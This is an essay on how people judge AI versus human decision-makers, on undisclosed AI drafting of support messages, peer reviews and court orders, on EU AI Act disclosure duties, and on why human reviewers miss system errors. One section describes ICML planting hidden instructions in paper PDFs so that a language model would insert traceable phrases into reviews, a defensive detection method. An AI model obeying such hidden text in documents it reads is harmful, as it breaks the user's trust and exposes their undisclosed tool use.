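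Lima and colleagues use the path model to explain why AI and humans received similar levels of blame. In this model, people first ask whether someone caused a bad outcome, then whether it was intentional. If it wasn't, they ask whether that person should and could have prevented it. The researchers suggest that participants saw AI and humans as equally connected to the outcome. But participants also judged the AI to have less obligation and less skill, which should have reduced its blame at the last step. Perhaps they assigned too little blame overall for a difference to be visible.

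Lima and colleagues cite other experiments with different results. In one, people blamed robots more than humans for failing to take a utilitarian action, such as sacrificing one person to save several. In another, people blamed robots and humans similarly when the robot acted autonomously and was the main cause of the harm. Their own earlier work found that people wanted to punish AI less than humans. They suggest that this doesn't contradict the bail results, because punishment has several purposes and their liability question covered only compensation.

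The most useful result for accountability concerns answerability, which got the highest ratings. Participants thought that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it, and they expected this of the AI almost as much as of the human. But the question doesn't show what kind of justification would satisfy them. Someone who agrees that "the AI program should justify its decision" might want a printout of the factors the program used, or might want an official to explain the decision and answer questions.

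Blaming software could also let people off too lightly. Lima and colleagues discuss *agency laundering*, in which an organisation distances itself from a suspect action by blaming its algorithm. They give the example of Facebook, which blamed an algorithm for creating antisemitic categories for advertisers. They think their findings support holding AI responsible alongside people, which would avoid this problem. But participants in the first experiment rated only the adviser, not the judge who followed the advice, so the experiment can't show whether people who blame the software blame the judge any less. If Marta's neighbours blame the software for her dismissal, it matters whether they still blame the manager and the director.

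### Whether a machine should decide at all

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), studied whether people think machines should make life-and-death decisions. In the first of their nine studies, 242 people from the United States and Canada read that driving sometimes involves such decisions. Half read that a human driver would make them in a new car model, and half that an autonomous computer program would. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human driver scored 4.33 for permissibility and the program 2.80. The difference is 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Some of it may reflect familiarity, since everyone is used to human drivers and few participants are likely to have ridden in a driverless car.

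The later studies found the same aversion in parole, medical and military decisions. It persisted even when participants read that the machine's decision had turned out well, so they weren't simply assuming the machine would get it wrong.

Bigman and Gray explain people's aversion to letting machines decide through mind perception. People judge minds by their *agency*, the capacity to reason, plan and act on intentions, and by their *experience*, the capacity to feel. They see machines as having limited agency and almost no experience, and the researchers found that these perceptions partly accounted for the aversion. However, making a machine seem more capable of feeling did not make people more willing to let it decide. Limiting the machine to advice reduced the aversion. Making it seem more expert also did, but only when the researchers made its advantage over humans especially obvious.

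People's judgments also depend on the kind of decision. Min Kyung Lee's well-known work on algorithmic management compares different management tasks, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes how opinions differ by task. For mechanical tasks, such as assigning work or drawing up a schedule, people find algorithms and human managers about equally fair. They associate the algorithm with efficiency and objectivity, and the manager with authority and the chance of social recognition. Marta's indifference to software drawing up her rota fits this finding. For hiring or evaluating someone's work, people find the algorithm less fair and feel worse about it. They think it lacks intuition, and they find it dehumanising for a machine to evaluate a person.

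### Human judges and robot judges

The most detailed evidence on courts comes from *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). In its first study, 1,710 people, chosen to resemble the US population, each read about a decision against a man called John Smith. An arbitrator refused him a refund on a $2,500 camera, a court denied him bail on a marijuana charge, or a court gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The vignettes varied whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow or impossible to describe in simple terms. Both the human and the algorithm were described as highly competent.

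Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated algorithms 0.47 points lower than humans, a difference the researchers call the *human-AI fairness gap*. The researchers repeated the study with 5,086 people, using only the bail case, and found a gap of 0.58 points. That is roughly a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than the aversion to machines in the driving study, but participants in the two studies answered different questions. Someone might think that a computer shouldn't decide who lives and dies, yet find little wrong with how a particular computer handled a particular bail request.

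The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these, so they describe the gap as consistent across cases. That seems too strong, because the estimates are imprecise enough that the sentencing gap could be more than half a point wider than the refund gap. The study therefore doesn't refute the idea that people mind machines more when a decision calls for judgement.

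A hearing raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow. People thought a hearing was worth having even when John had to speak to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The researchers propose *algorithmic offsetting*, the idea that an AI court could make up for its disadvantage by offering better procedures. In the second study, a hearing added 0.29 points and clear reasoning another 0.30, so an AI judge that offered both scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither.

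People still rated a human judge above an AI judge when both offered a hearing and clear reasoning, because these improved the human judge's ratings at least as much as the AI's. They can make up for the AI judge's lower rating only if the human alternative is worse in some other way. That may often be true in practice, since many courts and agencies can't afford a hearing for everyone, and a machine might provide one cheaply.

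The researchers also asked *why* people considered the algorithm less fair. They estimated how much of the gap came from each of four beliefs:

- that the algorithm was less accurate: 29%
- that it considered the facts less thoroughly: 27%
- that it understood John's perspective less well: 12%
- that John had less opportunity to voice his arguments: 2%

These results suggest that people want a human judge mainly because they expect a better decision. If so, their preference could fade as machines improve, and it offers limited support for a right, based on respect, to a human decision. But the percentages depend on a strong, untestable assumption that nothing else influenced both these beliefs and the fairness ratings after the researchers controlled for the decider and for participants' characteristics, such as their trust in legal authorities. The results also fit poorly with the theory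 that people object to machines because machines lack minds. The two explanations may overlap, though, because someone who thinks a machine can't reason properly will probably also expect it to be less thorough.

Participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the vignette described it as very accurate. A court that wants to change people's minds may therefore need to do more than publish a low error rate. The study didn't test this, because no participants were told that the machine was more accurate than the judge.

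### Reasons about the person's own case

Individual reasons seem to narrow the gap, while hearings don't seem to. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education. Everyone read about three disappointing decisions by public authorities: a refugee couldn't move to a centre near his sister, a mother didn't get a nursery place for her daughter, and a student didn't get into a master's programme. Some participants saw letters with a human signature, and others saw unsigned letters saying that the decision was fully automated.

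The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the nursery case, one letter gave no reason, and another said only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". A third described the general criteria for allocating places. The last two also discussed the mother's own application. One said the nurseries she had chosen were full, and the other said she might have got a place if she had considered nurseries further away.

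Participants rated the human decisions as fairer than the automated ones in every version. Without individual reasons, the gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale. It fell to 0.17 when the letter included the reason the application had failed, and to 0.21 when it included what would have changed the outcome. Individual reasons made both kinds of decision seem fairer, but had a larger effect on automated ones. The gap nearly disappeared in the student's case and narrowed in the nursery case.

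It isn't clear why individual reasons should help machine decisions more than human ones. People may assume a human official has looked at the case even when the letter doesn't say so, but need evidence that a machine has. A specific reason would then reassure them that the system took the applicant's circumstances into account. If a letter had told Marta "You picked 91 items an hour, and the minimum is 95", she would at least have known which number to dispute.

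However, reasons can also improve ratings without explaining anything. The reference to "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings by about a third of a point, even though an authority is supposed to follow the regulations anyway. When a human turned the student down, this phrase raised ratings as much as the individual reasons did. Participants could tell that a human had decided only from the signature, and that was enough to make the letter seem fairer. Marta's letter also had a printed name at the bottom.

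### When people prefer the machine

People don't always prefer human judgement. Psychologists call that preference *algorithm aversion*, particularly when it persists despite evidence that the algorithm performs at least as well. The opposite is *algorithm appreciation*, a term from a 2019 paper in which Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that people sometimes trust a computer's advice because they think computers are better than even human experts at objective tasks.

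People who show algorithm appreciation can still want a human judge. A defendant can't ignore a sentence the way someone can ignore advice. Someone guessing next month's sales wants the most accurate forecast available, but someone facing dismissal may also want a chance to explain. A manager could therefore welcome a productivity score when deciding about Marta and still object if his own boss used one to decide about him.

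But some studies have found that people prefer machines even for decisions about people. Henning and Langenbach mention such research on traffic control, law enforcement and university admissions. The admissions finding contrasts with their own, since their participants thought a human decision was fairer in that case, at least when no individual reasons were given. Details of the studies may explain the difference, such as whether the question reminds people that human selectors can be biased, but the findings show no consistent preference for humans or machines.

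### How little human involvement is enough

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) used vignettes on policing, school admissions and refugee placement that varied how much a human was involved. Henning and Langenbach cite it as evidence that more human oversight can make automated decisions seem fairer.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, July 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human decided, an algorithm decided, or a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Participants again thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone. When a human reviewed the recommendation, the gap disappeared, even if the human barely looked at it.

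Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier summary of the research, describes how some participants read that the judge's review was thorough and others that it was brief. The brief review closed the fairness gap completely. The researchers warn of *human-washing*, in which token oversight makes a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate. On this evidence, the thirty seconds that Marta's manager spent on her name might be enough to make her dismissal seem as fair to outsiders as if no software had been involved.

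These participants accepted token review even though they had read a description of it. This may be because each person saw only one version of the case. Someone who reads that a judge briefly reviewed a recommendation has no thorough review to compare it with, and may just notice that a judge was there. Tomas can make the comparison because he knows what reading a file would involve. In an experiment that showed both versions side by side, people might care about the difference.

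Human review closed the gap between human and robot courts completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. According to the Tinbergen summary, Black participants also saw a smaller gap to begin with. One possible reason is that people with less confidence in human judges see less harm in a robot judge and less benefit in having a human check it. If so, a deployer that adds a human reviewer to win public trust may persuade only the people who were already inclined to trust the courts.

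These experiments suggest that employers and public authorities gain little public approval by reviewing decisions carefully. A careful review takes much more work than a quick click, but onlookers may rate the two as equally fair. High fairness ratings therefore can't show that the oversight works.

### From invented cases to real decisions

Vignettes are good at isolating causes. In a comparison of real decisions by judges and algorithms, the cases would differ in many ways, and the algorithms might get the easier ones. In a vignette, John Smith has the same camera and the same complaint whether a person or an algorithm decides. But vignettes leave out much of what happens around a real decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) repeats a warning that hypothetical scenarios can miss the complicated ways people, organisations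 and technology affect one another.

Participants in these experiments have nothing at stake. The driving study paid them 20 cents each, and those in the bail study by Lima and colleagues spent about ten minutes on all eight cases. In the robot court studies, around a fifth of participants couldn't correctly say afterwards whether John had had a hearing. Marta would remember whether she had had one, so the experiments may underestimate how much a hearing matters to somebody who has waited months for it.

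Participants also learn from the vignette who made the decision and, in some studies, how good the decider is, which affected people usually don't know. Pintarich had to infer from a letter whether an official had considered his case, and he got it wrong. An experiment in which participants are told who decided can't show how people react when they later find out they were mistaken about it.

The robot court and German studies also described only bad outcomes. That makes sense if the aim is to learn what people will accept when they lose, but we can learn little from these studies about people who get what they asked for. A student who is offered a university place, for example, may not care whether a person or a system read her application.

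The samples also don't represent everybody. In the bail study, 59% of the first group were liberals, compared with about a third of Americans. Most of the other samples matched a national population more closely, but only that of the United States or Germany. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that research on how citizens see algorithmic fairness has come almost entirely from Western democracies. People who have to bribe an official to get a permit might feel quite differently about a machine making the decision.

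Much of this research is also older than the chatbots that millions of people now use. In 2020, talking to a computer about your bail application would have seemed far-fetched. People who have since discussed a medical problem or a divorce with a chatbot may find a hearing before one more natural, or they may dread it because they have seen chatbots invent facts. In the newer experiments, people still think an algorithm alone is less fair than a human, so the preference for humans hasn't disappeared. But we can't tell whether it is shrinking, because nobody has asked comparable people the same questions before and after chatbots became common.

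Finally, ratings don't show how people would act. Chen and colleagues worry that people who see robot judges as unfair will be less willing to obey the law, and a long tradition of research links perceived fairness to compliance. But their participants only chose a number from 1 to 7. A half-point difference might determine whether someone accepts a decision or appeals, or it might reflect a mild preference that people forget by the next day.

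## AI used without telling people who expected a person

Outside experiments, people usually have to work out who decided their case from signs such as a signature or a letterhead. Nothing in Marta's letter suggested that software had filled in her manager's name.

### What people read into a signature

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court states that it has a proper purpose and a serious legal basis, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) explained in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A judge can punish a lawyer whose filing doesn't meet these requirements. Most signatures aren't governed by such a rule, so readers rely on custom and assume that whoever signed a letter wrote it, or at least read it and meant it.

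Other signals add to this. A job title suggests that the person signing has the skill and the duty to judge the matter. A phrase such as "we have carefully considered your application" is a claim that somebody thought carefully about the application. A professional setting, such as a court or a scientific conference, suggests that rules and habits would have stopped anyone from skipping the work.

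These signals have never been perfect. Law clerks draft opinions for judges, and companies printed signatures on form letters long before they had AI. But it used to be hard to write a page of specific comments on a research paper without reading at least some of it, so the comments were evidence that somebody had. A language model can now produce such a page in seconds, so the comments no longer show that a person has judged the paper, even though the reviewer's title and the form of the review are the same.

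How much a false signal of human attention matters depends partly on what it accompanies. Marta may lose her job because of a faulty scanner if nobody considered her file. Someone who receives a letter of condolence that nobody composed misses out on the attention it seemed to express, but doesn't lose her job, money or rights.

### Messages of support

Koko is an online service on which people in distress receive support from other users. Koko promised "real people who truly get you" in its introduction, according to a report on downes.ca. In October 2022 the company gave its helpers a tool built on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Co-founder Rob Morris told Gizmodo that GPT-3 drafted replies, which helpers could edit, send or reject. Helpers sent about 30,000 of these messages, and Kowatek's *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users* reports about 4,000 recipients.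 Each recipient saw a note that the reply was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) adds that the note gave no details of what the bot had done.

Morris described the results on Twitter in January 2023. People had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and response times had halved, to well under a minute. But once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages, he said, "it didn't work". Koko had already withdrawn the feature after a few days.

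Many readers of the thread accused Morris of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent. He replied that Koko hadn't paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge. IFLScience's *Controversial Experiment Saw Mental Health Support Provided Using AI* reports that critics had trouble reconciling the claim that everyone knew about the feature with his remark about what happened once people learned of it. Perhaps the helpers knew because they pressed the button, while recipients saw the note but didn't understand it. The note's phrase "in collaboration with Koko Bot" could mean that software had corrected the spelling or written every word.

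Koko's experience is weak evidence about disclosure. Morris said he had no official data to share. The statistic he gave shows that the difference in ratings was unlikely to be due to chance, but not how big it was. He gave no figures for what happened after people found out. His remark to Gizmodo that the experiment "felt kind of sterile" may have been his own impression as much as the users'.

Vanderbilt University's message the following month did mention AI, and got its senders into trouble. On 16 February 2023, the office of equity, diversity and inclusion at the university's Peabody College sent an email about a shooting that killed three students at Michigan State University. Two deans and a graduate student signed it. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) reports that small print at the end credited a paraphrase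 from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a "personal communication", a label academics normally use to cite a private letter or conversation. Readers couldn't tell from the note how much of the email the chatbot had written.

After students protested, the associate dean who had signed the email apologised the next evening and called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment", according to *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) in the student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler. A day later, the head of the college announced a review. She said the email had bypassed the usual checks on communications, and both deans temporarily stepped back from their positions, according to the newspaper's *Peabody EDI deans to temporarily step back following ChatGPT-crafted message* (2023).

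Koko and Vanderbilt weren't making decisions about the people who received these messages, but a message of support is valuable largely because someone took the trouble to write it. Few people would mind if software wrote a parking notice, even one signed by a dean, because they would read it only for the information.

### Reviews of scientific papers

Peer reviews are closer to decisions, because conference organisers rely on these assessments by other researchers when they choose which papers to accept. An acceptance can affect whether a young researcher gets a job. Authors seldom learn who reviewed their paper, so they depend on the conference to make sure a qualified person has read it.

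The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, allowed reviewers to use language models for its 2026 meeting if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, cites an outside estimate that AI had generated 21% of the reviews. The estimate may be inaccurate, because methods for detecting AI-written text can be wrong. ICLR responded that it would penalise reviewers and authors who broke its policies, and would reject papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it.

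ICML made a more explicit promise for its 2026 conference. Reviewers could not use language models at all under Policy A, but under Policy B they could use them to understand a paper and polish the review. Authors could insist on Policy A, as ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains, and reviewers said which policy they were willing to follow. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or accepted either.

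Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers then checked whether reviewers had kept their word:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper, so that any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of coming up.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review.
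3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was merely pointing out the hidden instruction.

The search found 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. The organisers deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had failed the check. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also affected any co-authors, even those who had never seen the offending review.

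The organisers calculated a 0.0001 probability that they had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review. They are less certain about how many violations they missed. The method catches reviewers who give the PDF to a chatbot and paste in its answer, but not those who rewrite the answer. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among people who had promised to avoid AI must have been higher. If half of the reviews fell under Policy A, it would have been about 2%.

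ICML did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews, and some reviewers may have read the paper carefully before asking a chatbot to write up their opinion. But an author who had insisted on Policy A couldn't tell whether a reviewer had read the paper carefully or not at all.

### Court orders that nobody had checked

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers found false statements in them. The rulings were decisions about people, because a court order binds the parties to a case.

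Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case against the pharmaceutical company CorMedix. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the opinion's errors in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that their lawyers said they had never made. It also credited earlier rulings with quotations they didn't contain, and said courts had denied requests to dismiss other cases when they had granted them. The defence lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, and that the court had released an early draft by mistake.

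Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued an order on 20 July temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who weren't in the case, quoted phrases that aren't in the law, and relied on declarations from four people who may not exist. Three days later Wingate replaced it with a corrected version, also dated 20 July. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025), a post on a legal blog, relayed a newspaper's finding that the corrected version still cited a case that didn't appear to exist. Wingate called the errors clerical and refused to restore the original to the public record. After Senator Grassley wrote to him, Wingate (2025) disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity,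 an AI search and writing tool, to help draft the order.

The people bound by these rulings had good reason to think a judge had decided them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the rulings. In their letters of explanation, both judges wrote, "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", but neither explained how a draft that had skipped the usual review came to be issued as the judge's ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) observes that the admissions raise the question of how closely judges read what they issue under their names.

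Both judges tightened their procedures. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing, which he had previously told staff about only orally. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each case it cites. In a footnote to his replacement opinion, Neals acknowledged that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft, but the footnote, as he quotes it, doesn't mention AI.

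Wingate faced more serious consequences. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, overturned his later injunction against the law and reassigned the case to another judge. Wingate had said the errors didn't affect his core reasoning. According to extracts in The National Law Review's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026), the appeals court replied that he had removed the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. The court also thought he had misread the law, so AI wasn't the only reason for its decision.

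The appeals court blamed "the district court—or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for manipulating the law. The remark is sarcastic, but the problem is real, because a higher court can't sensibly review a judge's reasons without knowing whether the judge actually held them.

Judges have also been criticized for signing other people's work unchecked. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking citations that the parties had supplied. A judge who spoke at the conference Saxena covered took this as a warning that judges can be disciplined for signing AI-generated work unchecked. On that view, a judge's signature means the judge has checked the order, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

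### The incentive to stay silent

Vanderbilt's deans might have avoided the scandal by deleting the line of small print that disclosed their use of AI, and experiments suggest that the reaction wasn't just bad luck. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on trust in people and organisations that disclose using AI, including professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds. Participants who learned that a person or organisation had disclosed using AI for a task consistently trusted them less than comparison groups who received no such disclosure. The loss of trust persisted across different wordings, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology.

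Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to *legitimacy*, the sense that someone is doing a job in the accepted way. The penalty reflects more than a general preference for human deciders, because a professor who uses AI to mark essays still makes the final decision. Students may think that marking is the professor's job.

They also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it. Whether admitting it preserves more trust than staying silent depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager loses 10 points of trust by admitting to AI use and 20 by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is less than half. For most letters and reports, the chance is probably much lower than that.

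The people who get caught also tend to be careless. The lawyers in the CorMedix case noticed invented quotations, and ICML caught people who had pasted in a chatbot's words. If the intern's research had been accurate, the parties would probably never have learned about ChatGPT, even if the judge had read no more of the opinion than he did. We therefore can't judge how common hidden AI use is from publicly known cases, and people have little chance of finding out that AI was used in a decision about them if it contains no obvious mistake.

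Judges, too, can draw criticism for talking openly about AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in *Judging AI* (2025) that a voting-rights trial had shown him several ways generative AI could help judges. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, deciding an appeal in that litigation, criticised an interview the trial judge had given about using AI in an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". The court admitted that it wasn't certain whether the interview concerned the case before it. A judge who reads this could conclude that it is safer to use AI quietly than to discuss it. Morris reached a similar conclusion about Koko, telling Gizmodo that he shouldn't have tried to discuss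 the experiment on Twitter.

Judges may show the same reluctance in surveys. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), and 112 replied. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that fewer than 5% used it to inform or make decisions. But nearly four in five judges didn't reply, and those who use AI for the most sensitive work had the most reason not to. Saxena describes a survey of 135 judges in San Diego County in which only 10 to 12% responded and most were unwilling to discuss their use of AI.

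According to the Administrative Office's letter, the federal courts' interim guidance warns against handing decisions to AI and holds users accountable for their work, but only recommends that they consider whether to disclose AI use. That leaves the choice to individuals, for whom disclosure has an immediate downside, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Each scandal also makes readers more suspicious of honest letters, so a judge who reads every word may be distrusted because other judges don't.

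### What Article 50 requires

A law that requires everyone to disclose AI use could remove the advantage of staying silent. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains the Act's main transparency duties, but most of them concern conversations with AI and AI-generated content. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system its *provider*.

| Who has the duty | What it requires | Would it tell Marta that software drafted her dismissal? |
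|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | People must learn that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | No: she receives a letter and never deals with the system |
| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | The output must carry a mark that software can detect, with an exception for standard editing | No: she can't see such a mark, and it may not survive printing |
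| Deployer of a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | People exposed to the system must learn that it is operating | No: her scanner only counts items |
| Deployer that publishes deepfakes, or text informing the public about matters of public interest | The deployer must disclose that AI generated or altered the content | No: her letter is private |

The duty to disclose a chatbot has applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Act set for Article 50 to take effect. A later amendment gave providers of content generators already on the market extra time to add the marks.

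Marta needs to know whether a person or software produced the answers she gets, but the chatbot duty depends on who seems to be talking to her. If she phones the personnel office and an employee reads out answers that software wrote, she is talking to a person, so on its face the duty doesn't apply. Koko's arrangement would raise the same question in Europe, because a human helper pressed "send" on every message. A company could comply with the duty and still let software draft all its dismissal letters, as long as an employee's name appeared at the bottom.

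Another gap in the duty to label published text is that it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception makes sense for a newspaper, where an editor checks an article and answers for it, but readers can't see whether the review took place. If a European court published an AI-drafted judgment without a label, the public would have to trust that a judge had read it, and that kind of trust proved misplaced in Mississippi.

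The Act deals with notice of AI-assisted decisions separately, in its rules for high-risk systems. Under Article 50 alone, Marta's employer could put a chatbot on its appeals page that greets her with "You are talking to an AI assistant". She would know that a machine was answering her questions about the dismissal, but she could still believe that her manager had read her file.

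## Why a human reviewer often fails to catch the system's errors

If Marta's manager had opened her file that Friday, he might still have approved her dismissal. The file would have shown three weeks at 91 items an hour, which he already knew from the list. Reading it would have helped only if it contained something the system had missed and he had noticed and acted on it.

### What it takes to catch one error

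To catch the false record, the manager needed independent evidence, time, skill, authority and freedom from any penalty for disagreeing. He clearly had the authority, but probably none of the others.

*Independent evidence* is information that the system's output doesn't already reflect. Stock counts would have exposed the faulty scanner, but neither the manager nor the personnel officer who handled Marta's appeal saw them. A second reviewer who sees only the same wrong number adds almost nothing to the first review. An explanation of how the software reached its recommendation wouldn't have helped either, because the software calculated correctly from a false figure.

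Of the things a reviewer needs, time is the easiest to take away. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too heavily on software. A reviewer who has enough time may still be too tired to use it well. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a 2026 working paper on small business lending, lists mental fatigue among the things that reduce what loan officers add to an AI system's work.

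*Skill* here means knowing what a wrong output looks like. An experienced warehouse manager might know that good pickers rarely slow down overnight and that a sudden drop usually means broken equipment, while someone who joined last month would see only a low number.

*Authority* has to include the power to change the result. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that overseers need to understand when to step in and have enough control to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Marta's manager had a button for refusing, but the personnel officer might not have had one if her job was only to confirm that the company had applied its rule.

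Companies can penalise disagreement without meaning to. Suppose the warehouse requires a written justification when a manager refuses a recommendation, but not when he approves one. Approving takes one click, while refusing takes ten minutes, half the time he has for the whole list. If he keeps a worker who later performs badly, there is also a record that he overruled the system.

Changing the incentives can reduce one problem and worsen another. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* finds that judging loan officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approve makes their *soft information* more valuable. Soft information is what an officer learns about a borrower that isn't in the data, such as how well the borrower understands her own business. The same incentives reduce the harm from officers who put their own interests before the bank's, but they worsen the effects of fatigue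 and of reluctance to use the algorithm.

A reviewer generally needs all five of these at once. If each were present in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be present in only about a third.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Even a reviewer who has everything she needs may not use it. Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, a manager might dismiss Marta even though the stock counts on his desk contradict the system. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the system didn't raise an alarm. A radiologist might look less closely at a brain scan because the software marked nothing on it, and so miss a haemorrhage.

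Many review procedures show the reviewer only the cases the system flags, so the reviewer can't catch the ones it misses. Marta's manager receives a list of forty people the software recommends dismissing. If another picker's scanner counts every item twice, the inflated count keeps that picker off the list, and nobody reviews the record.

Automation bias is hard to get rid of because trusting the system is usually sensible. If the system is right 19 times out of 20, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time and finishes sooner than one who checks. Each correct output also gives her another reason to think checking is wasted effort.

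People don't always defer to software. Since 2011, Kentucky has required a risk assessment to inform every pretrial release decision. According to *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. This looks like algorithm aversion, although some judges may have had good reasons to disagree with the tool.

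Which tendency is stronger may depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do. Whether Marta picked 91 or 104 items is a fact that a manager with the right records can check, but nobody can look up whether she will be a good worker next year. A reviewer who disagrees with a forecast therefore can't yet show that it is wrong, and even an excellent forecast will sometimes turn out wrong.

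### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also reject outputs that were right. Whether review reduces the total number of errors depends on four quantities:

- *N*, the number of cases
- *e*, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- *c*, the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides

The number of errors left after review is

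N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

The first term counts the system's errors the reviewer missed, and the second counts the new errors the reviewer made. The formula assumes only two possible outcomes, such as dismissing or keeping a worker, so overriding a wrong output always produces the right one.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. Reviewers catch 30% of these, leaving 350, but they also override 2% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which adds 190. The total number of errors rises from 500 to 540. To reduce it at that override rate, reviewers would have to catch more than 38% of the system's errors.

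The same reviewers would do much better with a worse system:

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases without review | Errors after review (c = 30%, f = 2%) | Share of errors reviewers must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,560 | 8% |
| 5% | 500 | 540 | 38% |
| 1% | 100 | 268 | Impossible |

Reviewers of the most accurate system would increase the total number of errors even if they caught all 100 of the system's, because they would add 198 of their own. So as a system improves, the people checking it have to become more careful about overriding it. But they may become less careful, since they see fewer errors to learn from.

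In other words, review reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the 5% example, the reviewers override 340 outputs and are right about 150 of them, which is less than half.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious doesn't necessarily help, because suspicion raises both *c*, the share of errors they catch, and *f*, the share of correct outputs they wrongly override. A reviewer who overrode one output in ten at random would catch 10% of the 500 errors but also override 10% of the 9,500 correct outputs, leaving 1,400 errors instead of 500. Reviewers must be able to tell wrong outputs from right ones, which usually requires evidence that the system lacked.

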